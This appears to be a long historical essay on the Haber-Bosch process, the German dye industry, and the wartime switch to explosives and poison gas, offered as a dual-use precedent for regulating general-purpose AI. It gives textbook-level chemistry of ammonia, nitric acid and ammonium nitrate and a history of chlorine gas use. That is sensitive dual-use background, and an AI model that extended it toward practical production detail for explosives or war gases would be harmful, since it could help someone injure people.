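# Industrial chemistry and the Haber process as a dual-use precedent for general-purpose AI

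## The German chemical industry in 1914 and the question it raises for AI

The Haber process is the industrial synthesis of ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The German chemist Fritz Haber worked it out in the laboratory by 1909. The dye manufacturer BASF began running it at factory scale in 1913 under Carl Bosch, so many chemists call it the Haber-Bosch process. Ammonia is the starting material for most nitrogen fertilizer, but it can also be made into nitric acid, which explosives makers need.

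BASF was part of the strongest chemical industry in the world. During the First World War, that industry supplied Germany with fertilizer, raw materials for explosives, and the chlorine and phosgene that German troops used as poison gas. Much of this came from plants and laboratories that the firms had set up for civilian customers. Over the next eighty years, governments tried a series of ways to restrict chemical weapons while keeping the industry. By the end of the century, most states had outlawed poison gas altogether, and the industry had kept growing. In 2026, people cited this outcome to argue that the world could perhaps also ban dangerous uses of AI while keeping the technology.

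### Terms

A material, plant or body of knowledge is dual-use if it serves both civilian and weapon purposes. Towns, for example, disinfected their drinking water with chlorine long before armies released it over trenches. Abelshauser, von Hippel and Johnson, in *German Industry and Global Enterprise*, a history of BASF, write of the "dual-use structure of chemical production". The word "structure" fits because dual use lay as much in how the plants worked as in any one substance. A dye chemist could make a quite different product by slightly changing the raw materials, reagents or operating conditions.

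An intermediate is a chemical made on the way to a final product. Phosgene, a compound of carbon monoxide and chlorine, was an intermediate for several dyes and is also a lethal gas. A precursor is a chemical that can be made into a weapon agent or an explosive. The same chemical can be both, as dinitrotoluene was. Dye works made it as an intermediate for dyes, and one more treatment with nitric acid turns it into the high explosive TNT.

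Fixed nitrogen is nitrogen bound in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. Nitrogen gas makes up most of the air, but crops and explosives makers cannot use it until its molecules are split and the atoms bonded to hydrogen or oxygen. Sodium nitrate, which traders called Chile saltpetre, was the main commercial form of fixed nitrogen in 1914.

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. The closest equivalent in 1914 chemistry was organic synthesis, the building of carbon compounds to order, which began commercially with dyes and later extended to medicines and high explosives. The Haber process is narrower because it makes only ammonia, although ammonia has many uses. Any comparison with AI has to distinguish the Haber process from organic synthesis, because a rule that works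 for one may be useless for the other.

### Dyes, firms and laboratories

The industry grew out of coal tar, a black residue from heating coal in gasworks and coke ovens. In 1856 William Henry Perkin, an eighteen-year-old student in London, was trying to synthesize quinine and accidentally made a purple dye. British and French firms led the new dye trade for about a decade. German firms copied them at first, and by 1870 held about half the world market, according to Murmann's *The Coevolution of Industries and National Institutions* (2002).

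By 1914, making a dye took several chemical stages. The US Department of Commerce's *Aniline Color Industry* (1915), a letter from Secretary William Redfield to the Senate, gave the number of products at each stage. Tar distillers separated ten useful crude compounds, such as benzol and carbolic acid, from about 145 other substances in the tar. Chemists turned the ten crudes into nearly 300 intermediates, none of them dyes, and turned the intermediates into the about 920 dyes then on sale. Redfield noted that the same industry produced valuable medicines and "various high explosives".

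Estimates of Germany's share of world dye output differ. Murmann, drawing on the work of W. J. Reader, gives about 85 per cent at the outbreak of war, with Switzerland at 6.2 per cent, Britain at 3.1, the United States at 1.9 and France at 1.2. Meinzer (1998), in *"Productive Collateral" or "Economic Sense?"*, a study of BASF under French occupation, puts it at about 90 per cent for 1913. Redfield gives the lowest figure, 74 per cent of a world consumption worth more than $92 million in 1913. His letter argued for an American dye industry, so he had no motive to understate German dominance. But he added that Germany supplied over half of the materials that went into the rest. If those materials count as German, the share rises to about 87 per cent, so the estimates may differ partly because they use different rules for where a dye counts as made. About 85 per cent is a reasonable working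 figure.

The dependence on intermediates was in some ways more serious than the dependence on finished dyes, because a country could have dye factories and still be unable to make dyes without German supplies. Four American firms sold nearly 100 colours between them, but they made them largely by assembling nearly finished products from abroad. American plants made only four or five of the 300 intermediates, enough for about a quarter of what the country's dye works needed. The Swiss industry also bought its crude and half-finished materials mainly from Germany.

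Murmann attributes Germany's lead in dyes to the way its organic chemistry and its dye firms built each other up. Universities and companies exchanged staff, formed commercial ties and lobbied for each other, and the state gave direct support. The scarce input was trained people, who are much harder to seize, count or embargo than tar. Raw materials and local demand do not explain the lead. Germany imported much of its coal tar from Britain, where it was a waste product of gasworks, and the British cotton industry, an obvious customer for dyes, was still five times the size of Germany's in 1913. Redfield estimated that American coke ovens could yield enough crudes for the whole world's dyes if their owners recovered the by-products.

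Three firms dominated the German dye industry: BASF (Badische Anilin- und Soda-Fabrik) at Ludwigshafen on the Rhine, Bayer at Leverkusen near Cologne, and Hoechst just outside Frankfurt. By Murmann's count, 25 German dye firms were still in business in 1914, and these three each had about 22 per cent of the market. A smaller firm, Agfa of Berlin, had joined BASF and Bayer in an alliance known as the Dreibund, while Hoechst belonged to a rival group. The business was very profitable, and Redfield reported dividends averaging 22 per cent across the German companies. About 80 per cent of the country's dye output went abroad, and synthetic dyes were Germany's largest export.

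Organized research set the large firms apart. Together they employed about a thousand chemists in 1914, many of whom made and tested new compounds, nearly all without commercial result. Bayer and Hoechst also made drugs, so they had medical testing facilities and physicians who could report what a compound did to a living body. Murmann shows how much this organization mattered by comparing Jäger and Bayer, two firms from Barmen. Both had traded in natural dyes and entered the synthetic trade early, Jäger in 1858 and Bayer in 1863. Fifty years later Bayer had formal research laboratories and sold all over the world, while Jäger was a small family firm with less than one per cent of the German market.

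None of these companies considered itself an arms maker. They sold surplus nitrated toluene to the explosives industry, but their plants lacked the safeguards that insurers required for making explosives. In August 1914, the Prussian War Ministry asked the leading dye firms to produce explosives, but they refused and agreed only to supply nitrates as a raw material. Germany's capacity for chemical war was still latent, and the plants' owners had not planned it.

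### Why everyone needed Chile

Germany was strong in dyes but, like every other industrial power, weak in nitrogen. Farmers needed fixed nitrogen because intensive cropping strips it from the soil faster than rain and bacteria replace it. Armies needed it because modern explosives such as TNT and picric acid are made by treating organic compounds with nitric acid, and in 1914 most nitric acid came from saltpetre. Gale, in *Nitrates*, a wartime paper for the US Geological Survey, called nitrates the basis of "practically all explosives" and warned that the supply also directly affected the quantity and quality of food. He added that the older process for making sulphuric acid, another basic industrial chemical, also consumed sodium nitrate.

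Very few places had commercially useful nitrate deposits. India supplied a little potassium nitrate, under one per cent of world exports of natural nitrate by 1918. Almost all the other deposits lay in the Atacama Desert, which Chile had taken from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879–1883. 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate* (2014), an encyclopedia article by Manuel Bastias Saavedra, puts Chile's share of the world's nitrogen production in 1913 at over half. Travis (2015), in *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*, says Chile supplied two-thirds of the world's fixed-nitrogen fertilizer until 1914. The two figures can both be right, because the first is a share of all nitrogen production and the second a share of fertilizer only.

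By Gale's figures, Chile exported just over 3 million short tons of sodium nitrate in 1913. The salt is about one-sixth nitrogen by weight, so this comes to roughly 500,000 tons of nitrogen, which agrees with the annual consumption Ekstrand (1920) cited in *Award ceremony speech* when he presented Haber's Nobel Prize. Before the war, about four-fifths of Chile's nitrate exports went to uses other than explosives, chiefly fertilizer. The mines and the salt stayed the same, but once the war began, Bastias Saavedra writes, almost four-fifths went to military purposes.

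Chemists had worried about this dependence for years, mostly because it threatened the food supply. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned the British Association for the Advancement of Science that wheat supplies would fail once the Chilean deposits ran out. Some thought he exaggerated, and Travis reports estimates that the reserves would last anywhere from two decades to more than a century. The warning helped to set off a search for ways to fix nitrogen from the air. Norwegian engineers fixed it with electric arcs, which needed very cheap hydroelectric power. German chemists made calcium cyanamide, a fertilizer, from calcium carbide and nitrogen. World output of cyanamide reached 120,000 tons a year by 1914, but it was only about 23 per cent nitrogen, so it supplied about 28,000 tons of the element, little more than a twentieth of what Chile shipped. Coke ovens also gave off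 some ammonia as a by-product, though about 85 per cent of the nitrogen in the coal stayed in the coke or escaped as gas.

BASF entered this field for commercial reasons. More than 80 per cent of its sales revenue in 1913 still came from dyes, Meinzer writes, and the market for nitrogen fertilizer was potentially almost ten times as large as the dye market. Its first ammonia plant, at Oppau near Ludwigshafen, had a planned output of 30,000 tons of ammonia a year, containing about 25,000 tons of nitrogen. In 1914 the Haber process was therefore a promising new business, but it could not yet replace Chilean nitrate.

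The war then showed how exposed each country was. Germany had been the largest buyer of Chilean nitrate, but the encyclopedia's figures show that its share fell to zero within a year.

| Share of Chilean nitrate exports (%) | 1912 | 1913 | 1914 | 1915 | 1916 | 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 37.9 | 32.9 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Great Britain | 5.7 | 4.9 | 13.9 | 15.0 | 23.7 | 19.4 |
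| Rest of Europe | 31.6 | 43.6 | 37.5 | 60.4 | 34.3 | 23.3 |
| United States | 23.6 | 17.4 | 23.0 | 22.4 | 40.4 | 57.1 |

A German naval squadron off the Chilean coast interrupted the nitrate trade at first. A British fleet sank that squadron near the Falkland Islands on 8 December 1914, after which Britain controlled the shipments. By then Germany was short of ammunition. According to BASF's *1914 – 1918*, part of the company's published history, the government gave ammonia production the highest priority, and the Oppau works began converting ammonia meant for growing food into nitric acid for the explosives industry.

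The United States could still buy nitrate from Chile but did not want to rely on it. In June 1916 Congress passed an Act providing $20 million for a domestic nitrogen supply. The Act, which Gale quotes, covered products for "munitions of war" and products "useful in the manufacture of fertilizers". The armed forces would get the output first, and the government could sell the surplus. Legislators assumed that one plant would serve both purposes.

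### From 1909 to 1997

In July 1909 Haber showed BASF's chemists a laboratory apparatus that made liquid ammonia, and in 1913 the company opened the Oppau works. War broke out in August 1914. On 22 April 1915 German troops released chlorine at Ypres in Belgium, and both sides then used more lethal gases until the armistice of November 1918. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 forbade Germany to make poison gas and allowed Allied inspectors to check. Germany's former enemies began building their own dye and nitrogen industries. In June 1925 states signed the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas in war but not its manufacture. That December the leading German dye firms merged into IG Farben, which later became a main supplier to Nazi rearmament. The Allies seized it in 1945 and had broken it up by the early 1950s. In 1985, after Iraq had used gas against Iran, a group of exporting countries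 began to coordinate controls on the sale of precursors. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and states began signing it in January 1993. The convention, which entered into force on 29 April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and provides for inspections of civilian plants.

### The question for AI

AI developers now sell general-purpose models that companies use for programming, office work and research, and some of the same abilities could help someone break into computer networks or design a weapon. This raises the question of whether governments can restrict the weapon uses of a technology that serves the whole economy while leaving its other uses free. The comparison with chemistry entered that debate in March 2026. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reported that on 5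 March the US Department of War declared the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans. Some commentators had compared such companies to private makers of nuclear weapons, which no government would leave alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, replied that AI is closer to industrialization, and that when industrialization produced weapons, societies banned and regulated those particular uses. He mentioned chemical weapons only as one item in a list, but his claim is easiest to check against them, because governments spent most of a century trying to do what he describes.

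## How ammonia synthesis works and where fertilizer and explosives diverge

Ammonia forms when one molecule of nitrogen combines with three of hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways, so ammonia also breaks down into nitrogen and hydrogen. In a closed vessel the mixture reaches equilibrium when the two reactions go equally fast and the share of ammonia stops changing. Chemists knew this well before 1909, but under ordinary conditions the mixture either reacted far too slowly or yielded almost no ammonia.

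### Heat, pressure and yield

The reaction releases about 92 kilojoules of heat for each mole of nitrogen, because forming the bonds in ammonia releases more energy than breaking the bonds in nitrogen and hydrogen absorbs. Heating an equilibrium shifts it towards the side that absorbs heat, in this case nitrogen and hydrogen, so low temperatures favour ammonia. But the triple bond in a nitrogen molecule is very strong, and hardly any of these bonds break at low temperatures. Manufacturers therefore have to heat the gases to make the reaction fast enough, which lowers the yield.

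Pressure helps. Four volumes of gas turn into two, and compressing a mixture favours the side that takes up less room. The equilibrium condition makes this exact:

K = p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) × p(H₂)³)

Here p is the pressure each gas contributes, and K depends only on temperature. If the total pressure doubles and the composition stays the same, the top of the fraction grows fourfold and the bottom sixteenfold. The fraction is then a quarter of K, so more ammonia forms until the fraction equals K again. The table applies modern values of K to a mixture of one part nitrogen and three parts hydrogen, and treats the gases as ideal.

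| Temperature | Ammonia at equilibrium, 1 atmosphere | Ammonia at equilibrium, 200 atmospheres |
|---|---|---|
| 400 °C | 0.4% | 35% |
| 500 °C | 0.1% | 17% |
| 600 °C | 0.05% | 8% |

Haber's own estimate for 600 °C and 200 atmospheres was also 8 per cent, according to Travis.

A catalyst speeds up the reaction. Nitrogen molecules stick to its surface, which weakens their triple bond, and the nitrogen atoms then pick up hydrogen one atom at a time. The catalyst speeds up the forward and backward reactions alike, so it does not change the percentages in the table, but it allows the plant to run at a lower temperature, where the percentages are better.

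Even so, modern plants convert only about 15 per cent of the gas on each pass through the reactor. They cool the mixture until the ammonia condenses, draw off the liquid and send the remaining gas through again. This recycling eventually turns about 97 per cent of the gas into ammonia.

### From Haber's bench to Oppau

Haber began working on ammonia synthesis at Karlsruhe in 1904. At normal pressure and 1,000 °C, he reported a yield of only 0.005 per cent. The physical chemist Walther Nernst objected that even this was more than theory allowed, and the dispute pushed Haber to repeat the work at about 30 atmospheres. The new experiments confirmed his earlier results and gave him a reason to try much higher pressures. Henry Le Châtelier in France had patented a similar approach in 1901 but stopped after his apparatus blew up.

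Haber's English assistant, Robert Le Rossignol, built the apparatus that worked. It was made of steel, ran at about 200 atmospheres and stood less than a metre high. It already had the main features of an industrial plant: hot gas leaving the reactor warmed the gas coming in, the ammonia condensed out, and a pump returned the unreacted gas to the reactor. The best catalyst was osmium, a rare metal.

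BASF signed research contracts with Haber in 1908. In one version Travis gives, Carl Bosch came to see Haber's apparatus on 1 July 1909 with the chemist Alwin Mittasch and a mechanic. A bolt gave way under the pressure, and Bosch went home. The other two waited for the repair and saw liquid ammonia the next day.

BASF then needed a catalyst that was easier to obtain than osmium, since the roughly 100 grams it had acquired for early experiments was probably most of the world's supply. Mittasch's group ran 24 identical small test reactors, each holding about two grams of material. After more than 2,000 tests, they settled on iron with a small amount of a promoter, a substance added to make the catalyst more active.

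The reactor was just as hard to develop. The first steel tubes burst, and Bosch, who had trained in metallurgy, worked out that hot hydrogen under pressure was entering the steel and removing its carbon, which left the metal brittle. His engineers encased their test reactors in concrete because they expected explosions. In February 1911 he solved the problem by giving the reactor two walls. The inner wall was soft iron, which had little carbon to lose. The outer wall was ordinary steel and bore the pressure. Hydrogen that seeped through the inner wall escaped through small holes in the outer one before it could damage the steel. Bosch (1932) chose the apparatus as the subject of his Nobel lecture.

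The Oppau plant started up on 9 September 1913 with reactors eight metres tall. It made 20 tons of ammonia a day and soon 30. BASF got the nitrogen by liquefying air and the hydrogen from water gas, which is made from steam and hot coke. At first the company turned most of the ammonia into ammonium sulphate, a fertilizer that farmers already knew.

### Where the two routes part

Ammonium sulphate needs only ammonia and a source of sulphate, such as sulphuric acid or gypsum. The other main route goes through nitric acid. The plant passes ammonia and air over a catalyst to make nitric oxide, which then takes up more oxygen:

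4NH₃ + 5O₂ → 4NO + 6H₂O

2NO + O₂ → 2NO₂

The nitrogen dioxide dissolves in water to give dilute nitric acid. Wilhelm Ostwald had developed this method by 1901, and a plant at Gerthe in the Ruhr was using it on ammonia from coke ovens before the war.

Nitric acid goes into both explosives and fertilizer, so their production routes diverge at some point after ammonia. It reacts with more ammonia to form ammonium nitrate, and for this salt the routes diverge only when someone decides where to send it. BASF's *Fertilizer out of thin air* describes two farm products that contain ammonium nitrate. One is ammonium sulphate nitrate, a batch of which exploded at Oppau in 1921. German History Intersections' *Industrial Ammonia Synthesis according to the Haber-Bosch Process (1938)*, a caption to a photograph of the Merseburg plant, places the split earlier, at ammonia, which could become nitric acid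 for military use or fertilizer for farms.

| Stage | Fertilizer | Explosives |
|---|---|---|
| Making hydrogen and nitrogen | Yes | Yes |
| Ammonia synthesis | Yes | Yes |
| Oxidation to nitric acid | For nitrate fertilizers | Yes |
| Combining the acid with ammonia | For ammonium nitrate | For ammonium nitrate |
| Treating coal-tar compounds with the acid | No | For TNT and picric acid |

Only the last row is missing from the fertilizer side, and even that step had a civilian use in the dye works.

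One tonne of ammonia is enough to show how complete the overlap is. Suppose a works oxidizes half of it and loses nothing on the way. Each molecule of ammonia, with a relative mass of 17, then gives one molecule of nitric acid, with a mass of 63, so half a tonne of ammonia gives 1.85 tonnes of acid. The acid combines exactly with the other half-tonne:

NH₃ + HNO₃ → NH₄NO₃

The result is about 2.35 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, containing 0.82 tonnes of nitrogen. Real plants get somewhat less because they lose some nitrogen during oxidation. A farmer who spreads 100 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare could treat about eight hectares with it. During the First World War, munitions works on both sides mixed the same salt with TNT to stretch their supply. An observer could not tell from the synthesis, the acid plant or the raw-material accounts whether the salt was meant for fertilizer or explosives.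 A government that restricted ammonia to limit explosives would also have cut fertilizer, while promoting fertilizer would have added to its supply of explosives.

### The saltpetre promise

German commanders planned for a short war and made little provision for nitrogen. Germany used about 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, according to a 1919 newspaper account that Travis cites. Chile supplied 116,000 tons, or 52 per cent, and gasworks ammonia supplied 92,000. The rest came from cyanamide (6,000 tons), Norwegian nitrate (4,500) and the Haber process (4,000). The Haber figure looks too high, because Oppau, at 20 to 30 tons of ammonia a day, could have fixed only 2,000 to 3,000 tons of nitrogen by the end of the year. Even at 4,000 tons, the process met less than 2 per cent of demand.

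After the German advance stalled at the Marne in September 1914, the army faced a long artillery war. Planners estimated that it would need at least 12,000 tons of explosives a month, about twenty times the peacetime rate. In November, explosives works needed 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate. German troops had found somewhat more than a month's supply at that rate in Antwerp, where the retreating Belgian army had left it, and various companies also held stocks.

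Bosch had told Haber in late August that he did not expect to expand Oppau much in the near future. Within weeks the government asked him to expand it. The chemist Emil Fischer, who had reviewed the nitrogen supply for the War Ministry's raw materials office, recommended on 1 October that Germany adopt the Haber process on a large scale and turn the ammonia into nitric acid. When Bosch met War Ministry officials in Berlin, he was struck by how little they knew. He had to explain to them how high explosives were made and why this required nitric acid.

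BASF could make ammonia but could not yet make nitric acid in quantity. Platinum, the usual catalyst for oxidizing ammonia, had come from Russia and was now scarce. Mittasch had found an iron-based substitute that summer, which allowed Bosch to guarantee in October 1914 that an enlarged Oppau plant would meet the military's contract from about March or April 1915. BASF calls this pledge the *Salpeterversprechen*, or saltpetre promise. Haber negotiated the contract for the government, and the two sides finalized it in January 1915, after the battle of the Falkland Islands had ended any hope of new saltpetre supplies from Chile. The state put in six million marks.

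BASF began making concentrated nitric acid in May, a month or two late. Counting from October, the company had taken about seven months to turn a fertilizer plant into a supplier of explosives factories. That time is a fair early measure of latent war potential, the capacity of a civilian industry to turn to weapons production. BASF could move this quickly because it already had a working ammonia plant, a promising catalyst and chemists who knew both. A country starting from the 1909 apparatus would have needed years.

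### Oppau and Leuna

Ammonia output then grew quickly. DPMA, the German patent office, says the Oppau plant was making 40 tons a day after its first year. Output reached 80 tons a day by January 1916 and about 250 by the start of 1917.

By then BASF was building a second works. Oppau lay within reach of French aircraft, which first bombed it on 27 May 1915, and Bosch lobbied the government to fund a plant in central Germany. In April 1916 BASF agreed to pay for construction, and the state agreed to subsidize the war work. Construction began the next month at Leuna, near Merseburg. The site was close to water, brown coal and gypsum. Gypsum is of no use in explosives but can replace sulphuric acid in making ammonium sulphate, so the location also suited peacetime business.

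In August 1916 Paul von Hindenburg and Erich Ludendorff took over the army command, and they soon demanded that industry double or triple munitions production. The Leuna plant shipped its first tank wagons of ammonia on 27 April 1917, less than a year after construction began. Its planned capacity rose from 36,000 tons a year to 75,000 and then to 160,000.

| Date | Oppau (tons of ammonia a day) | Leuna (tons of ammonia a day) | Nitrogen fixed in a year at that rate (tons) |
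|---|---|---|---|
| September 1913 | 20 | – | 6,000 |
| Autumn 1914 | 40 | – | 12,000 |
| January 1916 | 80 | – | 24,000 |
| Start of 1917 | 250 | – | 75,000 |
| April 1917 | 250 | about 100 (capacity) | 105,000 |
| End of the war | 250 | 400 | 195,000 |

The last column is each daily rate multiplied by 365, so it overstates output in years when the plants were still growing. But by the end of the war, the Haber process was fixing nitrogen at a rate not far below Germany's total consumption in 1913. Strotmann (2021), in *Nitrogenous Fertilisers in Germany*, describes the result as an almost entirely new domestic nitrogen industry. War orders had paid for much of this industry, which would need other customers in peacetime.

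### What farmers lost

During the war, manufacturers turned far more of the new ammonia into nitric acid for explosives than into fertilizer. In November 1914, explosives works needed 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate, which contained about 3,300 tons of nitrogen. At that rate, they would need roughly 40,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Germany's sources other than Chile had supplied about 106,000 tons in 1913. If explosives took 40,000 tons of that, some 66,000 tons would remain for farms and all other users, less than a third of what the country had used before the war. New plants later increased the supply, but the army's demands also grew.

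Officials hoped cyanamide would make up some of the loss, and the agriculture ministry favoured it, but many farmers did not. It was new and awkward to spread in spring, and a suitable spreading machine became available only at the end of 1915.

German harvests fell well below their pre-war level, and in the winter of 1916–17 many people in the cities lived largely on turnips. The shortage of nitrogen was one cause, but the army had also taken men and horses from the farms, and bad weather and potato blight ruined much of the 1916 potato crop. Pre-war yields had depended on bought fertilizer, so it is clear enough that the nitrogen shortage reduced harvests, but it is much harder to tell by how much.

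### Did the Haber process keep Germany in the war?

The dates do not fit the claim, common in popular accounts, that the Haber process saved Germany from an early defeat. BASF made no concentrated nitric acid until May 1915. Even in January 1916, its Oppau plant was fixing nitrogen at a rate of only 24,000 tons a year, while explosives had required 40,000 tons a year at the November 1914 rate. 1914-1918-online, following the historian Gerd Hardach, makes the more careful claim that without the ability to make synthetic nitrogen, Germany would have run short of munitions and lost the war by 1915. That claim covers all synthetic nitrogen, including cyanamide.

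Other sources supplied the army through the first winter. Captured and existing stocks helped, though the Antwerp nitrate was only enough for weeks. Coal was also a large source of ammonia. Gasworks ammonia had supplied 92,000 tons of nitrogen in 1913, more than twice what explosives needed at the November rate, if the government was willing to take it from farmers. But Germany lacked the capacity to turn that ammonia into nitric acid. The pioneering plant at Gerthe had made only 1,495 tons of the acid in 1911. Its owners now offered to build twenty plants that would together make the equivalent of 6,000 tons of sodium nitrate a month, less than a third of the November requirement.

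The main producer of concentrated nitric acid at the start of the war was BASF's rival Hoechst, which made 150 tons a day, increasingly from cyanamide ammonia. By December 1914 Hoechst had acquired almost half the shares in a cyanamide works at Knapsack, near Cologne, and the next year it expanded the workforce there from 60 to 400. In March 1915 the government commissioned further cyanamide plants from another company, Bayrische Stickstoffwerke. This was sensible at the time, because cyanamide used a proven process and simpler equipment, while the Haber process had been running at a single site for eighteen months. Hoechst was still making more nitric acid than BASF in 1918, 375 tons a day to 140, although some of its ammonia came from Oppau.

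The case for the Haber process is much stronger for the last two years of the war. By the end, cyanamide output had risen to an annual rate of nearly 600,000 tons, containing about 138,000 tons of nitrogen (23 per cent). The Haber plants at Oppau and Leuna were together fixing about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year. To replace their output, Germany would have had to make about 850,000 more tons of cyanamide a year, more than doubling an industry that had already grown twentyfold. Cyanamide also needed a great deal of electricity, and power shortages were holding back the existing works. A plant near Bitterfeld that fixed nitrogen with electric arcs closed early in 1917, mainly for lack of brown coal.

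Without the Haber process, Germany would probably still have had enough nitrogen to fight through 1915, though its farms would have suffered badly. But it probably could not have met the munitions programme of 1917 and 1918 without cutting the remaining fertilizer supply much further.

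## How dye works and university chemists were turned to poison gas

The dye firms refused to make explosives in August 1914, but within eight months German troops were using chlorine from the chemical industry to kill soldiers in Belgium. The firms had spare capacity because they sold most of their dyes abroad, and the government's ban on dye exports, followed by the British blockade, closed most of those markets. By October, Bayer and Hoechst were looking for military uses for their products. Carl Duisberg, the head of Bayer, worked with Walther Nernst on a secret army commission, and Albrecht Schmidt ran similar trials at Hoechst.

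German chemists began with irritants, meant to drive soldiers out of cellars that shrapnel could not reach. In October 1914 the German army tried a sneezing powder at Neuve-Chapelle in northern France, without success. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian troops in Poland, but the liquid hardly evaporated in the cold. Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, now wanted a chemical that would put men out of action permanently.

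### Why a dye industry could make gas

Each of the main German war gases was closely connected to a civilian product. Manufacturers already sold chlorine for bleaching and disinfection and shipped it in steel cylinders. Germany made about ten times as much of it as Britain. Phosgene was a dye intermediate. Germany made mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin and lungs, using an intermediate that BASF already produced for synthetic indigo. From 1917, Germany also used arsenic compounds. Hoechst already sold the first effective drugs for syphilis, which contained arsenic, and its chemists knew how to handle such substances.

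The firms' research methods mattered as much as their products. During the war, the laboratories that had screened new dyes and drugs began making and testing hundreds of potentially lethal compounds. A drug laboratory could search for poisons using the same process, except that it would keep the toxic compounds instead of rejecting them.

The search turned up little new. After the war Haber told Allied investigators that chemists had already made and studied all the important war gases before 1914. Any country with a good chemical library could therefore have looked them up, but few could make them by the ton, and fewer could do so without poisoning their own workers.

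Even Germany needed some purpose-built facilities, such as the army's special depots for filling shells with mustard gas, which was dangerous to handle. But until 1916 the firms could meet the demand for gas by modifying their existing plants.

### Haber as go-between

Haber moved from Karlsruhe to Berlin in 1911 to direct the new Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physical Chemistry and Electrochemistry, endowed by the banker Leopold Koppel. When war broke out, he volunteered and became an unpaid go-between with no clear official post. He knew the industrialists from his ammonia work with BASF, the professors as colleagues, and the War Ministry because he advised it on raw materials. In April 1918 he compared pre-war Germany to a house in which the general lived on the best floor and greeted the scholar politely, but went through the industrialist, another tenant, whenever he needed something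 from the scholar. Haber wanted the general and the scholar to deal with each other directly.

Haber proposed chlorine to Falkenhayn. It is heavier than air and would sink into trenches. Germany had plenty of it but was short of shells and propellants, for the same reasons that had driven the army to synthetic nitrates. 1914-1918-online's *Haber, Fritz* (2017) credits Falkenhayn with the idea of blowing the gas out of cylinders. Haber would have preferred to fire it in shells, but he accepted cylinders because they saved ammunition.

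Cylinders also gave German officials a legal argument. The Hague agreements of 1899 and 1907 prohibited poison and shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, but officials could claim that a cloud from a cylinder was not a shell. Haber was still making this argument to a parliamentary committee in the 1920s. Friedrich (2016), in *A brief biography of Fritz Haber (1868-1934)*, calls it a "legalistic shell game".

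### Ypres, 22 April 1915

From February 1915, special troops posing as disinfection crews moved to the front near Ypres. They buried 5,730 gas cylinders along about six kilometres of forward trenches, then waited for a suitable wind, calling off seven attempts. The infantry disliked the heavy work and the waiting. British commanders had several days' warning but assumed the attempt would fail.

In the early evening of 22 April the wind turned and the crews opened the valves. Jones, in *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War*, says they released 150 tonnes of chlorine, while Friedrich gives 167 tons. The amounts may well be the same, since 150 metric tonnes is about 165 American short tons.

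The cloud reached French and Algerian troops who had no protection, and many of them fled. German infantry took more than 1,800 prisoners and about 50 guns. They could not go much further because Falkenhayn had not provided reserves. He regarded the attack mainly as a diversion to hide the movement of troops to the Eastern Front.

Nobody made a reliable count of the victims. Friedrich puts the first attack at 5,000 casualties or more, with about 1,000 dead, some of them Germans. For a second attack two days later, he gives another 10,000 casualties and 4,000 dead. The combined totals of 15,000 casualties and 5,000 dead go back to Allied accounts, and many historians think they are too high.

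The figure for the second attack is harder to believe. By then Canadian troops were holding the line with improvised protection, and the Germans pushed it back only moderately. It would be odd if this attack had killed four times as many men as the first, which caught the defenders unprepared. The combined total of 5,000 dead is therefore doubtful, though roughly 1,000 dead on 22 April is plausible.

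The surprise did not last. In May the British army issued treated cotton pads, and in June 2.5 million flannel hoods soaked in a neutralizing solution. Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, had correctly warned before the attack that the Allies would copy it and that the wind there usually blew towards the Germans.

### An institute under military command

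Haber's institute spent the first months of the war looking for better explosives and for substitutes for scarce materials. On 17 December 1914 an explosion there killed the physical chemist Otto Sackur, and his colleague Gerhard Just lost his right hand. The institute soon stopped serious work on explosives, and it turned to gas some time in the first half of 1915. Historians cannot date the change more precisely because few of the records survive.

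The institute's first large task was to find protection against gas, which the army command asked Haber to do at the end of April 1915. By the end of January 1916, the whole Western Front had masks. In November 1915, the institute set up a department to study enemy gases and develop new ones. Other departments tested filters, measured toxicity on animals, and checked the gases that the firms delivered.

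The army took over the institute in stages. In February 1916 it began paying all the institute's costs, and the Max Planck Society's *Science in the First World War* says the institute reported directly to the Supreme Army Command from that year. Other accounts date the formal transfer to early 1917, when a new chemical department under Haber took control. By the spring of 1916, the institute was already working almost entirely for the army.

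In October 1916 the institute had 77 scientists and engineers and just over 100 other staff. A year later it employed about 1,500 people, including 150 scientists and engineers. Most of the support staff were women. By one count, it had 2,000 staff by the end of the war. The institute filled its grounds with barracks and kennels, then took rooms from its neighbours. The physicist Lise Meitner, who worked next door, complained that Haber's people treated her institute like conquered territory.

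*The Gas Mask in Interwar Germany*, a history of chemical protection, presents the institute as an early blueprint for the later alliance of armed forces, industry and universities. That fits how it was organized, with teams from several sciences working to a military plan. But most of the people still worked in industry. Towards the end of the war, about 1,000 scientists supported the German gas effort, and Bayer alone employed 200 chemists, more than the institute's entire scientific staff.

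### Why academics joined, and who objected

Patriotism was the most common motive. In August 1914 Haber wrote to the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius that Germans saw it as their "ethical duty" to defeat their enemies and secure a lasting peace. Most of his colleagues also believed that Germany was fighting a just war. Haber also argued that gas was humane because it would break the stalemate and save millions who would otherwise die from shells and machine guns. This argument depended on Germany winning before its enemies could respond with gas of their own.

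Gas research also brought money and rank. By September 1917 the institute's budget was fifty times its peacetime level. The Kaiser promoted Haber from sergeant to captain after Ypres. Haber valued the promotion highly, although Friedrich notes in *Fritz Haber at one hundred fifty* that professors who were not Jewish typically became majors.

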